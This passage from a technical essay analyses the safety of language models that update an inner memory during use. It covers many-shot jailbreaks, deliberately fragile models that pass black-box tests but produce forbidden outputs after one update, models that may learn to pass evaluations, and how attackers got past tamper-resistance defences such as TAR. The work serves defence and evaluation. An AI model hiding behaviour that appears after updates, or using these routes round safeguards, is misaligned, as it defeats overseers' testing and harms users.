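No study from 2026 appears to repeat the before-and-after comparison of intercept and slope on a newer model. The closest is *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used two older models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It tracked each model's internal representation of a fixed harmful request as the number of harmful examples before the request rose from one to 16. With one example, the representation lay among those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily as examples were added, and with 16 it lay among those of harmless requests.

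Chen and colleagues argue that reading the examples has the same effect as fine-tuning on them, which, if right, would make these experiments directly relevant to test-time training. But their derivation assumes this equivalence, because it starts by writing the shifted representation as the result of a gradient step on the examples. That step also averages over the examples. If their gradients all point in much the same direction, adding more examples barely changes the average, and the formula then fails to explain why the shift grows with the number of examples.

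The measurement shows that the examples change how the model represents the request, not only which words it produces. The same adaptability can also improve safety. Chen and colleagues found that adding one example of a refusal after the request substantially reduced harmful answers, including in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anil and colleagues had earlier cut the rate of harmful answers from 61% to 2% in one test by surrounding the prompt with warnings.

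These curves may partly measure the effect of a longer context rather than learning from examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the length of the context mattered more than its content.

### From attention to an inner memory

How far these results apply to an inner memory depends on the kind of attention. In linear attention, the matrix the model builds up as it reads is an inner memory, so learning from context and updating the memory are the same process. Softmax attention, which the Llama models use, has no such matrix.

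It is possible to describe softmax attention as a change of weights, and Chen and colleagues do so. Let A be the input that the next layer, with weights W, would receive for a query without the context, and let ΔA be what the context adds. Then

W(A + ΔA) = (W + (WΔA)Aᵀ/‖A‖²) A

The term added to W resembles a write in a delta-rule layer, but both A and ΔA depend on the query. A different question about the same text therefore implies a different weight change, so a service has no single W_t to save between conversations.

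The difference could affect the shape of the learning curve. Suppose an attention layer reads n harmful examples, each with similarity score s to the query, and one safety instruction with score r. Softmax gives the examples a total weight of

n eˢ / (n eˢ + eʳ) = n / (n + c),  where c = e^(r−s)

If this weight is also the probability of a harmful response, the NLL is log(1 + c/n), which is close to c/n when n is large, a power law with an exponent of one. Training that strengthens the safety instruction raises c, and therefore the intercept, but does not change the exponent, as Anil and colleagues observed.

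This toy model cannot be the whole explanation, since real exponents vary with model size. But it shows that a fixed exponent could come from softmax averaging over its inputs, without a separate learning rule that safety training leaves unchanged. A gated delta-rule memory does not average in this way, and under a steady push from the text its curve is exponential, like that of the one-number memory. A safer start would also help much more in the softmax model than in the Bayesian example. Raising c from 10 to 10,000 moves the softmax model's even point from 10 examples to 10,000, whereas the same thousandfold change moved the Bayesian example's from 4 to 14.

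All of these mechanisms make harmful behaviour more likely as examples accumulate, and several formulas may fit a few dozen noisy points equally well. A good fit is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism. In models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, which mix the two kinds of layer, a single learning curve would combine the effects of both.

The intercept and slope also do not correspond neatly to W_0 and φ. A transformer has no W_0, so its intercept reflects all of its weights. A flatter curve of harmful answers could come from the layers that read an inner memory rather than from what the memory stores. Ackerman and Panickssery trained every layer and measured only the responses, so their results cannot show whether the harmful examples left a weaker trace inside the model or later layers learned to ignore it. Either change would make the model safer in that test, but only a weaker trace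 would be a precedent for constraining what an inner memory learns.

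## Why good behaviour before an update does not fix behaviour after it

Developers mostly test a model by sending it requests and reading its answers. This is called black-box testing because the tester never looks at the model's weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, proves that no amount of black-box testing can show that a model will still behave well after one small, harmless update to its weights.

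### Two definitions of alignment

Bakman and colleagues begin with a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where x is a query and y is a response that the model must not give to it. For instance, x might be a request for help building a bomb and y a set of working instructions. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

The second definition adds an update set V, which is the data someone uses to train the model further, and a loss L. One gradient step of size η produces the weights

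θ⁺ = θ − η ∇L(θ; V)

The model has post-update alignment for V if it is still statically aligned after an update changes its weights to θ⁺, whatever the step size η. Since η can be zero, this includes static alignment before the update. The definition is lenient because it considers only one step, while real fine-tuning takes many, but it is also very strict because it covers step sizes larger than anyone would use.

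### Two networks that differ only when they learn

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Let

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

The output depends only on the product of the weights. A network with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 returns x for every x, and so does one with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so the two cannot be distinguished by their outputs.

We now train each network for one step on a single example, x = 1 with a target of 0.9, using the loss ½(f(1) − 0.9)². Both networks output 1, so both have an error of 0.1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight. A step size of 0.1 gives the following results.

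| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before (w₁, w₂) | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Gradients (w₁, w₂) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01, 1 |
| Weights after (w₁, w₂) | 0.99, 0.99 | 9.999, 0 |
| Output for x = 1 | 1 → 0.98 | 1 → 0 |

The first network moves a little towards the target. In the second, w₁ is large, so the small w₂ gets a large gradient, and the step erases the value of w₂.

If 0 is the forbidden output, the second network fails after this step. The first also fails under the strict definition, because a step of size 10 would take both its weights, and so its output, to 0. If every negative output for x = 1 is forbidden instead, only the second network fails. After a step of size η, the first network's output is (1 − 0.1η)², which is never negative, while the second's is negative for every step size between 0.1 and 1,000.

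### The two theorems

The proof of the first theorem does the same thing with matrices. It takes two linear layers, W₁ followed by W₂, and inserts an invertible matrix A and its inverse between them:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)

The network computes the same function as before, but its gradients now depend on A. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose A so that one step on V produces the forbidden response to a chosen query. In the two-weight example, A is the number 0.1, and changing it can move the updated output to any value below about 0.98 but never above. If the network has at least two hidden units, and those units represent the forbidden query differently from the update data, changing A can move the output in either direction.

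A model can therefore be aligned before an update and misaligned after it, and a tester with unlimited queries cannot tell which models will stay aligned. This holds for both harmless and harmful update data, under mild conditions. One condition is that the model makes some error on the update data, since otherwise the gradient is zero. The proof uses a squared-error loss and updates only the last two layers, though Bakman and colleagues say the argument extends to other losses.

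A is chosen after V and η. So for any given update there is a network that fails on it, but the theorem does not show that a single network fails on every update.

Bakman and colleagues measure misalignment by the number of forbidden pairs that a model produces, and their second theorem concerns how many a network can hide. In a two-page summary of the work, they state that a single update can bring out any m forbidden pairs as long as m is at most h − 1, where h is the hidden width, the number of units between the two layers. With 4,096 hidden units, that is up to 4,095 pairs. Each pair is one exact query with one exact response, so the count does not translate directly into a number of dangerous topics. The result also describes what someone could build rather than what a typical model contains.

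In an experiment consistent with this, researchers trained low-rank adapters on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to hide random ten-token sequences that the model would produce only after an update. The number of sequences they could hide grew roughly in proportion to the adapters' rank, which they raised from 2 to 16. They conclude that larger models can hide more, but they varied the number of trainable weights within one model, not its size.

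### Language models that fail after one step

Bakman and colleagues also built deliberately fragile versions of two chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which behave well until someone updates them. The update was one gradient step on 32 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples. The table gives the share of responses to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, that an automated judge rated safe. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

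| Data for the single step | Llama, ordinary | Llama, fragile | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| Alpaca, original 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Alpaca, other examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model did better on this test than the ordinary one, so a tester choosing by score would have picked the fragile one. The results for honesty and privacy were similar. A fragile Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 55% to 6% after an update. Before its update, another revealed none of the information it was supposed to have forgotten, but afterwards it revealed all of it.

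More training did not repair the damage. After 200 steps on the original examples, the fragile Llama model still answered safely only 19% of the time. The maths problems had little effect in the table, but this depended on the step size. When the researchers built a fragile Llama model for steps ten times larger than those in the table, one step on maths problems raised its average score from 1.0 to 4.9, according to a second judge that scored responses from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). For steps ten times smaller, they could not build a convincing fragile model. Their attempt with Llama gave unsafe answers to almost half the requests before any update, and the update hardly changed that.

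### Whether ordinary training produces such models

The theorems prove that fragile models exist, and the experiments show that people can make them. Neither shows that ordinary post-training produces them, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their results for two ordinary models are evidence against it, since the largest drop for either model in the table is under seven percentage points. However, both models are small, and each update was a single step on harmless text. Antonelli and colleagues did measure erosion in ordinary models, but it came from adapting to the harmful requests themselves.

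The risk therefore depends partly on where a model comes from. A company that trained its own model has little reason to suspect a deliberate trap, but a company that downloaded the weights cannot rule one out by sending queries.

Unlike the networks in the proof, the fragile language models also do not behave exactly like the ordinary ones before the update, so a thorough enough test might expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model can train it to pass any fixed set of tests. This seems right for published benchmarks but less convincing for tests the builder has never seen.

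### From gradient steps to a learned update rule

All of this concerns ordinary weights and plain gradient descent. In a model with an inner memory, the update depends on φ. Nobody appears to have proved a version of the theorem for that case, so the argument for extending it has to rely on how the architectures work.

The tester's problem is worse in one respect, because some parts of an update rule affect the output only after a write. In-Place TTT, for example, forms its targets with a convolution and a projection that have no effect until the first chunk of text ends. Two otherwise identical models could differ completely in those parts and still give the same answers to every prompt that fits in one chunk, even without a carefully chosen matrix A.

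The tester is better off in another respect, because a long prompt to a model with an inner memory triggers many updates, and a question at the end of the prompt tests behaviour after them. Queries to an ordinary model never trigger an update. If the memory starts from W_0 each time, the whole model is a fixed function of its input, and unlimited queries would in principle reveal all of it. So the strict impossibility result does not apply here. Testers still face the more familiar difficulty that their time is limited and the possible inputs are practically endless.

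Write R_φ(c, q) for the model's response to question q after it has read context c. Two update rules φ and φ′ can satisfy

R_φ(c, q) = R_φ′(c, q)

for every context and question in the test set, and still differ on a longer context or one of a different kind.

Suppose the one-number memory again starts at M = 1, and the model refuses while M is positive. Under one rule, β is zero for hostile text, so M never moves. Under another, β is 0.001, and M falls to 0.81 after 100 hostile updates and 0.21 after 500. The model still refuses at that point, exactly as it does under the first rule, but it starts to comply at update 693. A tester who saw only the model's behaviour and stopped at update 500 would give both rules the same score, although reading the memory would have revealed the change by update 100.

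Rules can also diverge on unfamiliar text of ordinary length. A gate that stays nearly closed for hostile English prose might open for the same content in a rare language or a table of data, and testing more English would not reveal this.

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the point for agents that save lessons from experience. If two updates give a checker identical evidence, any decision rule based on that evidence must treat them alike, and recalibrating the rule cannot distinguish them. In one example, an agent in a simulated sushi bar has to reach a destination without disturbing the food. The agent earns the same score in the same number of moves after either of two updates, but after one of them it knocks the sushi aside.

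One proposed remedy is to run a candidate update and an equally scored alternative from the same saved state, then have a language model compare everything the agent did. In a test with ten rounds of self-updating, the share of runs in which the agent got worse at some point fell from 30.4% to 0.4%. The experiments used small programs and written notes rather than fast weights, but they suggest that observing what an update does is much more useful than relying on a summary score.

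### What an evaluation would need

Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. For an inner memory, the most direct approach is to let the model read a long stream of realistic text and then test it.

The streams should include harmless material, because safety can decline without an attack. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves, and found that safety fell in every one. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a useful design in which agents first gather experience on harmless household tasks and then face separate harmful instructions. Neither study used an inner memory, but the same before-and-after comparison would work for one.

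Testing at a single length is not enough, because the memory in the example above fails late, while the transformers that Antonelli and colleagues updated were usually at their worst after one or two steps. A tester could save the memory after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and at the longest context the developer supports. Any design that updates in chunks also needs tests just before and after the first update.

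Each question should then go to a fresh copy of the saved state, because otherwise the first question changes the memory the model uses to answer the second. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) warns that a model that keeps learning may also learn from the tests how to pass them. Discarding each copy after its question prevents this.

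Access to the model's internals would make the tests more informative. A tester could record how far the gates open for hostile and ordinary text, how large the writes are, and whether the model gives the same answers with its memory held at W_0. This last comparison would help separate the effect of the memory from that of ordinary attention, but any difference would need careful interpretation because holding the memory fixed puts the model in a state it was never in during training. The Oxford initiative suggests checking whether the internal features that implement refusal survive each batch of updates, but acknowledges that mature tools for this do not exist.

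Even a good evaluation gives a statistical result. If 300 randomly chosen streams produce no failures, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar streams would produce one. That bound does not apply to a stream that an attacker has searched for. The result may also not last. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) experimented with self-updating agents and found that the check used to accept or reject an update agreed with performance on later, unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

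### Certifying a model that keeps learning

Certifying a model before release still makes sense if the system clears the model's memory, provided that the tests include long conversations, but it is much less useful if the memory is saved. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) points out that if models develop through use, there will be at least as many models as users, and an audit before release will soon be out of date for all of them.

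Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reach a similar conclusion in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They warn that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour if a malicious user feeds it poisoned data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. They suggest monitoring after release, but note that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

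In January 2026, the Oxford initiative considered continual learning at scale still some way off for frontier models. Research has since advanced, and in November *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discussed a 27-billion-parameter system that adjusts its own weights and can repair a version of itself that researchers have broken.

The initiative proposes detailed logs of what a model learned, continuous certification instead of a single approval, and drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state. Logs would help investigators after an incident. Drift bounds are harder to get right because the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. In the two-weight example, the step changes each network's weight vector by exactly 1% of its length, yet one output falls by 2%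 and the other by 100%. A bound on changes in behaviour would be better, but evaluators would again have to choose which inputs to test.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) calls the loss of certification the "binding cost" of continual learning in deployed models. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file. The paper's method stores new knowledge in a separate file, within the small rounding gaps of a compressed model's weights, so an operator can always recover the original exactly. The paper does not claim that the original's validation applies to the updated model. Likewise, keeping a copy of an inner memory's W_0 provides a tested state to return to, but no evidence about the state in use.

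A certificate could instead cover a whole region of possible weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) computes a connected region in which every setting of the weights provably meets a given specification. An update that stays inside the region needs no further proof, whatever data or algorithm produced it. The obstacle for language models is that a program cannot mathematically check a specification such as "refuses harmful requests".

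Medical regulators already approve some products that will change. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each planned change. A regulator could treat an inner memory similarly by certifying its update rule along with a testing procedure. But the FDA's approach assumes that someone validates each change before it reaches patients, and an inner memory can change with every token.

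*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their environment, recommends running each candidate update on a fixed set of tests and then trying it out without giving it full authority. If problems appear, the operator can stop the learning, return to an earlier version, restrict what the system does or call for human review. A service that saves W_t between sessions could put it through the same process before loading it again.

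Liability would be harder to settle. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of an AI tool gradually makes it discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but did not intend it, and knows far less about the model than its developer does. Regulators might respond by inspecting individual copies of the model, which would raise privacy concerns. These could be serious for a saved inner memory, because its contents come from what the user has told it.

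Requiring developers to freeze everything would avoid these problems, but Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that a frozen system gets worse as the world around it changes. Their examples include Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool whose developer trains on users' reactions and releases new versions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. One such update led users to accept suggestions 28% more often. Even at that pace, the developer can test each version before releasing it, which isn't possible with a memory that changes within a conversation.

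### The cost of testing

The main practical objection to realistic testing is the amount of resources it needs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post, argues that testers could invent a large synthetic memory but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. Testing the deployed system at regular intervals would avoid the simulation but take a lot of resources. Companies might then run simpler tests and hope that the results carry over to realistic conditions.

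Testing a memory that the system clears looks manageable. Reading 300 streams of 100,000 tokens each comes to 30 million tokens, a thousandth of what Google used to train its largest published Titans model. The tester can save states along the way, so each stream needs to be read only once to test every length and every question. But if a million users each had a saved memory, testing every memory with 50 questions once a night would require 50 million answers. Duan and colleagues' method takes more computation per update, because it replays every alternative on every test task.

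The slower a memory forgets, the more history a tester must simulate. If even its slowest part retains almost nothing after a few thousand tokens, the tester can run that many realistic tokens instead of reproducing months of use. A memory like In-Place TTT's never forgets, so if a service saves it, a harmless-looking session from the first week would still have its full effect a year later. The tester would have to reproduce the whole year to know the memory's state.

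## Training the update rule for safety

Long tests can show that a model's refusals weaken as its memory fills, but they cannot prevent it. To prevent it through training, a developer would have to score the model's safety both before and after memory updates, and use those scores to train the update rule.

Let c be a stream of text that the model reads in m stages. Write W[j] for the state of the memory after stage j, so that W[0] is the starting state W_0, and let θ stand for all the slow weights outside the update rule. The developer would choose θ, φ and W_0 to minimise

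E_c [ L_task(W[m]) + λ · (1/(m+1)) · Σ_(j=0…m) L_safe(W[j]) ]

E_c is the average over streams. L_task is the model's error at useful work after it has read the whole stream, such as answering questions about a contract on page 3. L_safe measures how badly the model handles a set of harmful requests when its memory is in a given state. It could be the direct preference optimisation loss, with a refusal as the preferred response. λ sets the weight of safety relative to usefulness. If m is zero, the safety term scores only W_0, which is roughly what training on short requests and refusals does.

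The formula scores the model's behaviour, not the contents of its memory, so training could lower the safety loss by changing either what the memory stores or how later layers use it.

### Why every stage needs a score

A model can fail in the middle of a stream and recover before the end. In the earlier one-number memory example, if M starts at 1 and the step size β is 0.1, M falls to −0.76 after 20 hostile updates and returns to 0.79 after 20 more updates towards 1. A score taken at the end would look fine, although the model would have complied with harmful requests from update 7 to update 25.

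Scoring only the end of a long stream also makes some parts of the model very hard to train. The table shows the derivative of M after n hostile updates with respect to the starting value M_0, the step size β and the stored value v (−1 here).

| Hostile updates n | Effect of M_0 | Effect of β | Effect of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −7.7 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.005 | −0.57 | 0.995 |
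| 200 | 0.0000000007 | −0.0000003 | 1 |

After 200 updates the refusal is long gone, and a slightly smaller β would make no visible difference, so a score taken there gives training almost no correction for β. The correction is strongest at around the tenth update. A score at that point would train the memory to write more slowly on such text, and later scores would then start to matter. Once β has dropped to 0.01, the correction peaks at around the hundredth update.

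The correction for v does not fade. If a developer scored only the final state of very long streams, training would mostly change what the memory stores and leave the gates unchanged.

### The average stream and the worst one

The formula above averages over streams. A stricter version replaces the average with the maximum over a set C of streams, so training lowers the loss on whichever stream does the most damage.

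Average loss and worst-case loss can favour different update rules. Suppose one rule has a safety loss of 0.01 on 999 of 1,000 streams and 5 on the last, while another has a loss of 0.02 on all of them. The first rule has the lower average loss, at just under 0.015. But an attacker who finds the bad stream can use it every time, and the second rule is far better against that attacker.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, draw the same distinction for models whose weights anyone can download. An ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident, which is an average-case problem, while an adversary will search for an attack that works. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence covers, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools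 for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for an inner memory might be that its safeguards withstand any stream of up to 100,000 tokens that an attacker could find in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody can compute the maximum over all such texts. A developer can only search for bad streams, by trying many candidates or by repeatedly editing a text to raise the safety loss, so the quality of the search limits the quality of the training. A compromise is to minimise the average safety loss over the worst 1% of sampled streams, which is easier to estimate than a maximum and gives bad streams more weight than an ordinary average does.

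### One step of training

With this objective, a single training step would go roughly as follows.

1. Draw a stream with a random number of stages. It might contain 10,000 tokens of ordinary office work, then a hostile document, then more office work.
2. Set the memory to W_0.
3. Copy the memory and put harmful requests to the copy, along with harmless requests that look similar. Compute L_safe from the responses, then delete the copy.
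4. Read the next stage from the saved state, with the update rule running as it would in use. Repeat step 3, and continue in this way until the stream ends.
5. Ask questions that need the useful content of the stream, and compute L_task.
6. To train against the worst case, do all of this for several streams and keep the one with the highest safety loss.
7. Trace the combined loss back through the memory updates to get gradients for θ, φ and W_0, and change all three slightly.

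The developer keeps the new θ, φ and W_0 and discards the memory states. Most of the methods this training needs already exist. Kim and Kothari branch off from a stream to ask recall questions in much the same way. Tandon and colleagues have trained a three-billion-parameter model on 164 billion tokens by differentiating through its updates, but their loss was next-token prediction with no safety term.

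### A network that learned to retain

The closest demonstration that such an objective can change an update rule comes from image classification. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) studies catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill while learning another. Its method is called Automated Continual Learning.

Their network contains matrices that rewrite themselves. At each step, the current matrix produces an output, a key, a query and a step size. A delta-rule update then changes the whole matrix, including the parts that will produce the next key and step size. Outer training sets only the starting matrix, W_0, in these layers, so W_0 contains the update rule, much as it does in Hope.

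The network reads 15 labelled images from each of five classes (task A) and then the same number from five other classes (task B). The labels are random in every sequence, so the network can learn them only from the examples. If W_A is its state after task A and W_AB its state after both, the training loss is

−log p(A | W_A) − log p(B | W_AB) − log p(A | W_AB)

where p(A | W) is the probability that the network in state W gives to the right label for a new image from task A. The last term scores how much of task A survives learning task B.

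The retention term kept the network from forgetting task A when task A used handwritten characters and task B used photographs. Without the term, accuracy on the characters fell from 97.6% to 22.9% after the network also learned the photographs, close to the 20% expected from guessing. With the term, accuracy was 98.3% before and 98.2% after. The term did not reduce accuracy on the photographs, which was 54.4% with it and 52.8% without it. It also helped on image collections that the network had not seen in training. After learning handwritten digits and then a new set of photographs, the network classified 81.5% of the digits correctly with the term and 43.7% without it.

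The model retained less of task A when both tasks used photographs. In one such pair, accuracy on task A fell from 53.8% to 46.2% after task B, even with the term.

Irie and colleagues also found that, in the networks without the term, loss on earlier tasks rose as outer training made the networks better at learning new ones. They argue that gradient descent more easily produces a learning rule that ignores old knowledge than one that protects it. If language models behave similarly, training that improves a memory's ability to learn could make it worse at retaining safe behaviour, unless the training also scores that behaviour.

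The learned rule did not extend well to longer sequences. A network trained on sequences of five two-class tasks scored 92.3% on five tasks, 82.0% on ten and 67.6% on twenty, where chance is 50%. Testing with more examples per class than in training could also lower accuracy. In one setting, a network trained with five examples per class scored 74.6% when tested with five and 65.5% when tested with fifteen.

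The experiments were small, with only two self-modifying layers. When Irie and colleagues put such layers on top of a large pretrained vision model, the combined model scored 68.3% and 61.5% on simplified versions of two benchmarks, while other methods had scored above 80% on the full versions. The number of loss terms also grows quickly, from 15 for five tasks to 210 for twenty, because the training scores every earlier task at every boundary. Safety training would avoid this problem because it can use the same set of harmful requests at every stage.

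A more important difference is that nobody chose the photographs to erase the characters. A hostile document might be written for exactly that purpose.

### Simulating the attacker

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to undo its safety training, and ordinary refusal training rarely withstands this. Tamper-resistance training simulates the attacker's fine-tuning in an inner loop and adjusts the original weights so that the attack has little effect.

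Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They wanted the model to recognise people's professions from short biographies but be of no help in identifying their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" to make gender harder to identify. At each step of outer training, a simulated attacker fine-tuned the model to identify gender. The outer loop then changed the original weights to make the fine-tuned model worse at this, while keeping the original model good at recognising professions.

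When training simulated 16 steps of fine-tuning, the defence held against real attackers who took up to 1,000 steps and tried 50 combinations of settings. The attackers did about as well as they would have with a randomly initialised network. The same kind of training with no simulated steps gave no visible protection, so scoring the model after an update mattered a great deal.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, scaled the idea up to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), first removes the model's apparent knowledge of a dangerous subject. It then simulates 750 attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps each and trains the model not to regain that knowledge at any point during them. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. They tested the model against 24 to 26 attacks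 per subject, most of which took 500 steps.

| Subject | Dangerous subject, no defence | With TAR | With TAR, average after attacks | Ordinary subjects, no defence | Ordinary subjects, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The best of the earlier methods that Tamirisa and colleagues tested let accuracy in biosecurity climb back to 61.3% on average.

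Results for refusals, which matter more here, were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary model complied with 72.5% of jailbreak attempts on average. The model with TAR still complied with more than 60%, and its score on a test of conversation dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Training a model so that an update doesn't teach it a subject seems easier than training it to keep refusing after one.

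### How well these defences hold up

Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a related defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. They first repeated the original attacks with the training data in a different random order. They ran three biosecurity attacks on TAR, five times each. Two of these had originally failed completely and one had partly succeeded. In the new runs, the best attempt at each raised accuracy above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. RepNoise also failed in some runs.

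The attack succeeded more reliably after small changes to its settings. Qi and colleagues suspect that much of TAR's protection comes from instability. The first few steps of fine-tuning produce huge gradients that wreck the model, so an attacker who avoids those large early steps gets past most of the defence.

The dangerous knowledge also seems to have stayed in the models. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text restored much of TAR's lost accuracy, and 100 harmless examples were enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. In the first released TAR model, changing the prompt format raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45% without fine-tuning.

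Tamirisa and colleagues responded by revising their paper and models. They found that a dataset meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained some of the dangerous material, which had caused the weakness to prompt format. Qi and colleagues confirmed that cleaning the dataset and retraining removed this weakness, but the new model reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that a software fault had made their tests reuse data orders from training. After they corrected it, the protection held for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but results varied at 1,000 steps, the length Qi and colleagues had used.

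The two accounts are therefore closer than they first appear. TAR slows many attacks, but a determined attacker can still get through. Averaging results across attacks hides this. In the original biosecurity tests, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) continues the work on tamper resistance by using larger simulated attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that an attacker has less to recover. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, describes filtering as the biggest advance so far but still considers the barriers to attackers very low. Filtering would probably help less with an inner memory, because a user can supply the missing material in a document. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*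 argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations without changing any weights.

### Why the results may not transfer

In tamper-resistance research, the attacker chooses the data, the loss, the step size and the number of steps, and the defender chooses only the starting weights. With an inner memory, the user chooses only the text, and the developer controls the rest.

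Training the update rule should make the developer's job easier. TAR has to find a starting point from which every route to harmful behaviour is slow, whereas a trained update rule could block those routes, for example by setting β to zero for hostile text. Users also could not avoid large early steps by choosing gentler settings, because the model computes its own step sizes. Bakman and colleagues prove that two models with identical answers can react very differently to the same update, which leaves room for training to produce one that reacts well.

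But a trainable update rule has more ways to satisfy the objective without becoming safe. It might close its gates only for text that resembles the hostile streams in training. TAR's protection was similarly less consistent against kinds of fine-tuning that its simulated attacks did not include. The later layers might also learn to ignore the memory only when they recognise the wording of the safety questions.

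The defender's aims also differ. After an attack, a TAR model's accuracy was often low on ordinary subjects too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker has to repair the model. In a chat model it would be a serious fault, because anyone could disable an assistant by getting it to read a malicious web page.

None of this protects a model once someone else has its weights. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3, for instance, can retrain φ directly. Safety training of the update rule would therefore mainly protect models that people use through a service.

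The results should transfer best to end-to-end test-time training, where the inner loop runs gradient descent on some of the model's ordinary weights. A developer could apply something like TAR to W_0 there, with the advantage of already knowing the loss and step size that every update will use.

### Deciding what must survive

Before training, the developer has to specify which behaviour must stay the same while the memory learns. Some cases are easy. The model should refuse to help build a bomb whatever documents it reads, and its answer to "Who is the tenant?" should change with every new contract. Other cases depend on where the text came from. A hospital's system prompt may properly allow a model to discuss lethal doses with pharmacists, but the same permission in a patient's email should have no effect. The training streams would need to include both versions, with a different correct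 response for each.

Henderson and colleagues note that this kind of training only covers harms that the developer has already identified and has data on. They also found that a badly chosen loss can make the training ineffective. If training simply maximises the error on a yes-or-no question, the model may learn to always give the wrong answer, which an attacker can then reverse. They guarded against this by letting the simulated attacker rescale the model's outputs before scoring them.

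When Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but stayed low in later ones. They got protection along the whole simulated attack only when they instead maximised the entropy of the model's predictions, which rewards uncertainty. For refusals, they used the direct preference optimisation loss, computed at points along the attack. A developer could use this method for an inner memory almost unchanged, though its modest results are a reason not to expect too much.

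### Including long harmless use

Training only on streams of attacks would be poor preparation, because harmless text can weaken a safeguard before an attack begins. In the one-number memory with a forgetting gate, 300 harmless tokens reduced the number of hostile updates needed from seven to one.

Early versions of TAR broke under attackers who fine-tuned first on harmless data and then on dangerous data. Tamirisa and colleagues added 64-step attacks of this kind to the training, switching from harmless to dangerous data at a random point, on average about two-thirds of the way through. Accuracy after the corresponding 500-step attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 biosecurity attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the change seems to have helped against other attacks as well.

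For an inner memory, the harmless training data should resemble real use and vary widely in length. It should also include material that only looks dangerous, such as a security manual or a crime novel, which the memory should learn normally. Otherwise, the easiest way to lower the safety loss may be to stop learning from anything suspicious.

### Gradients through many updates

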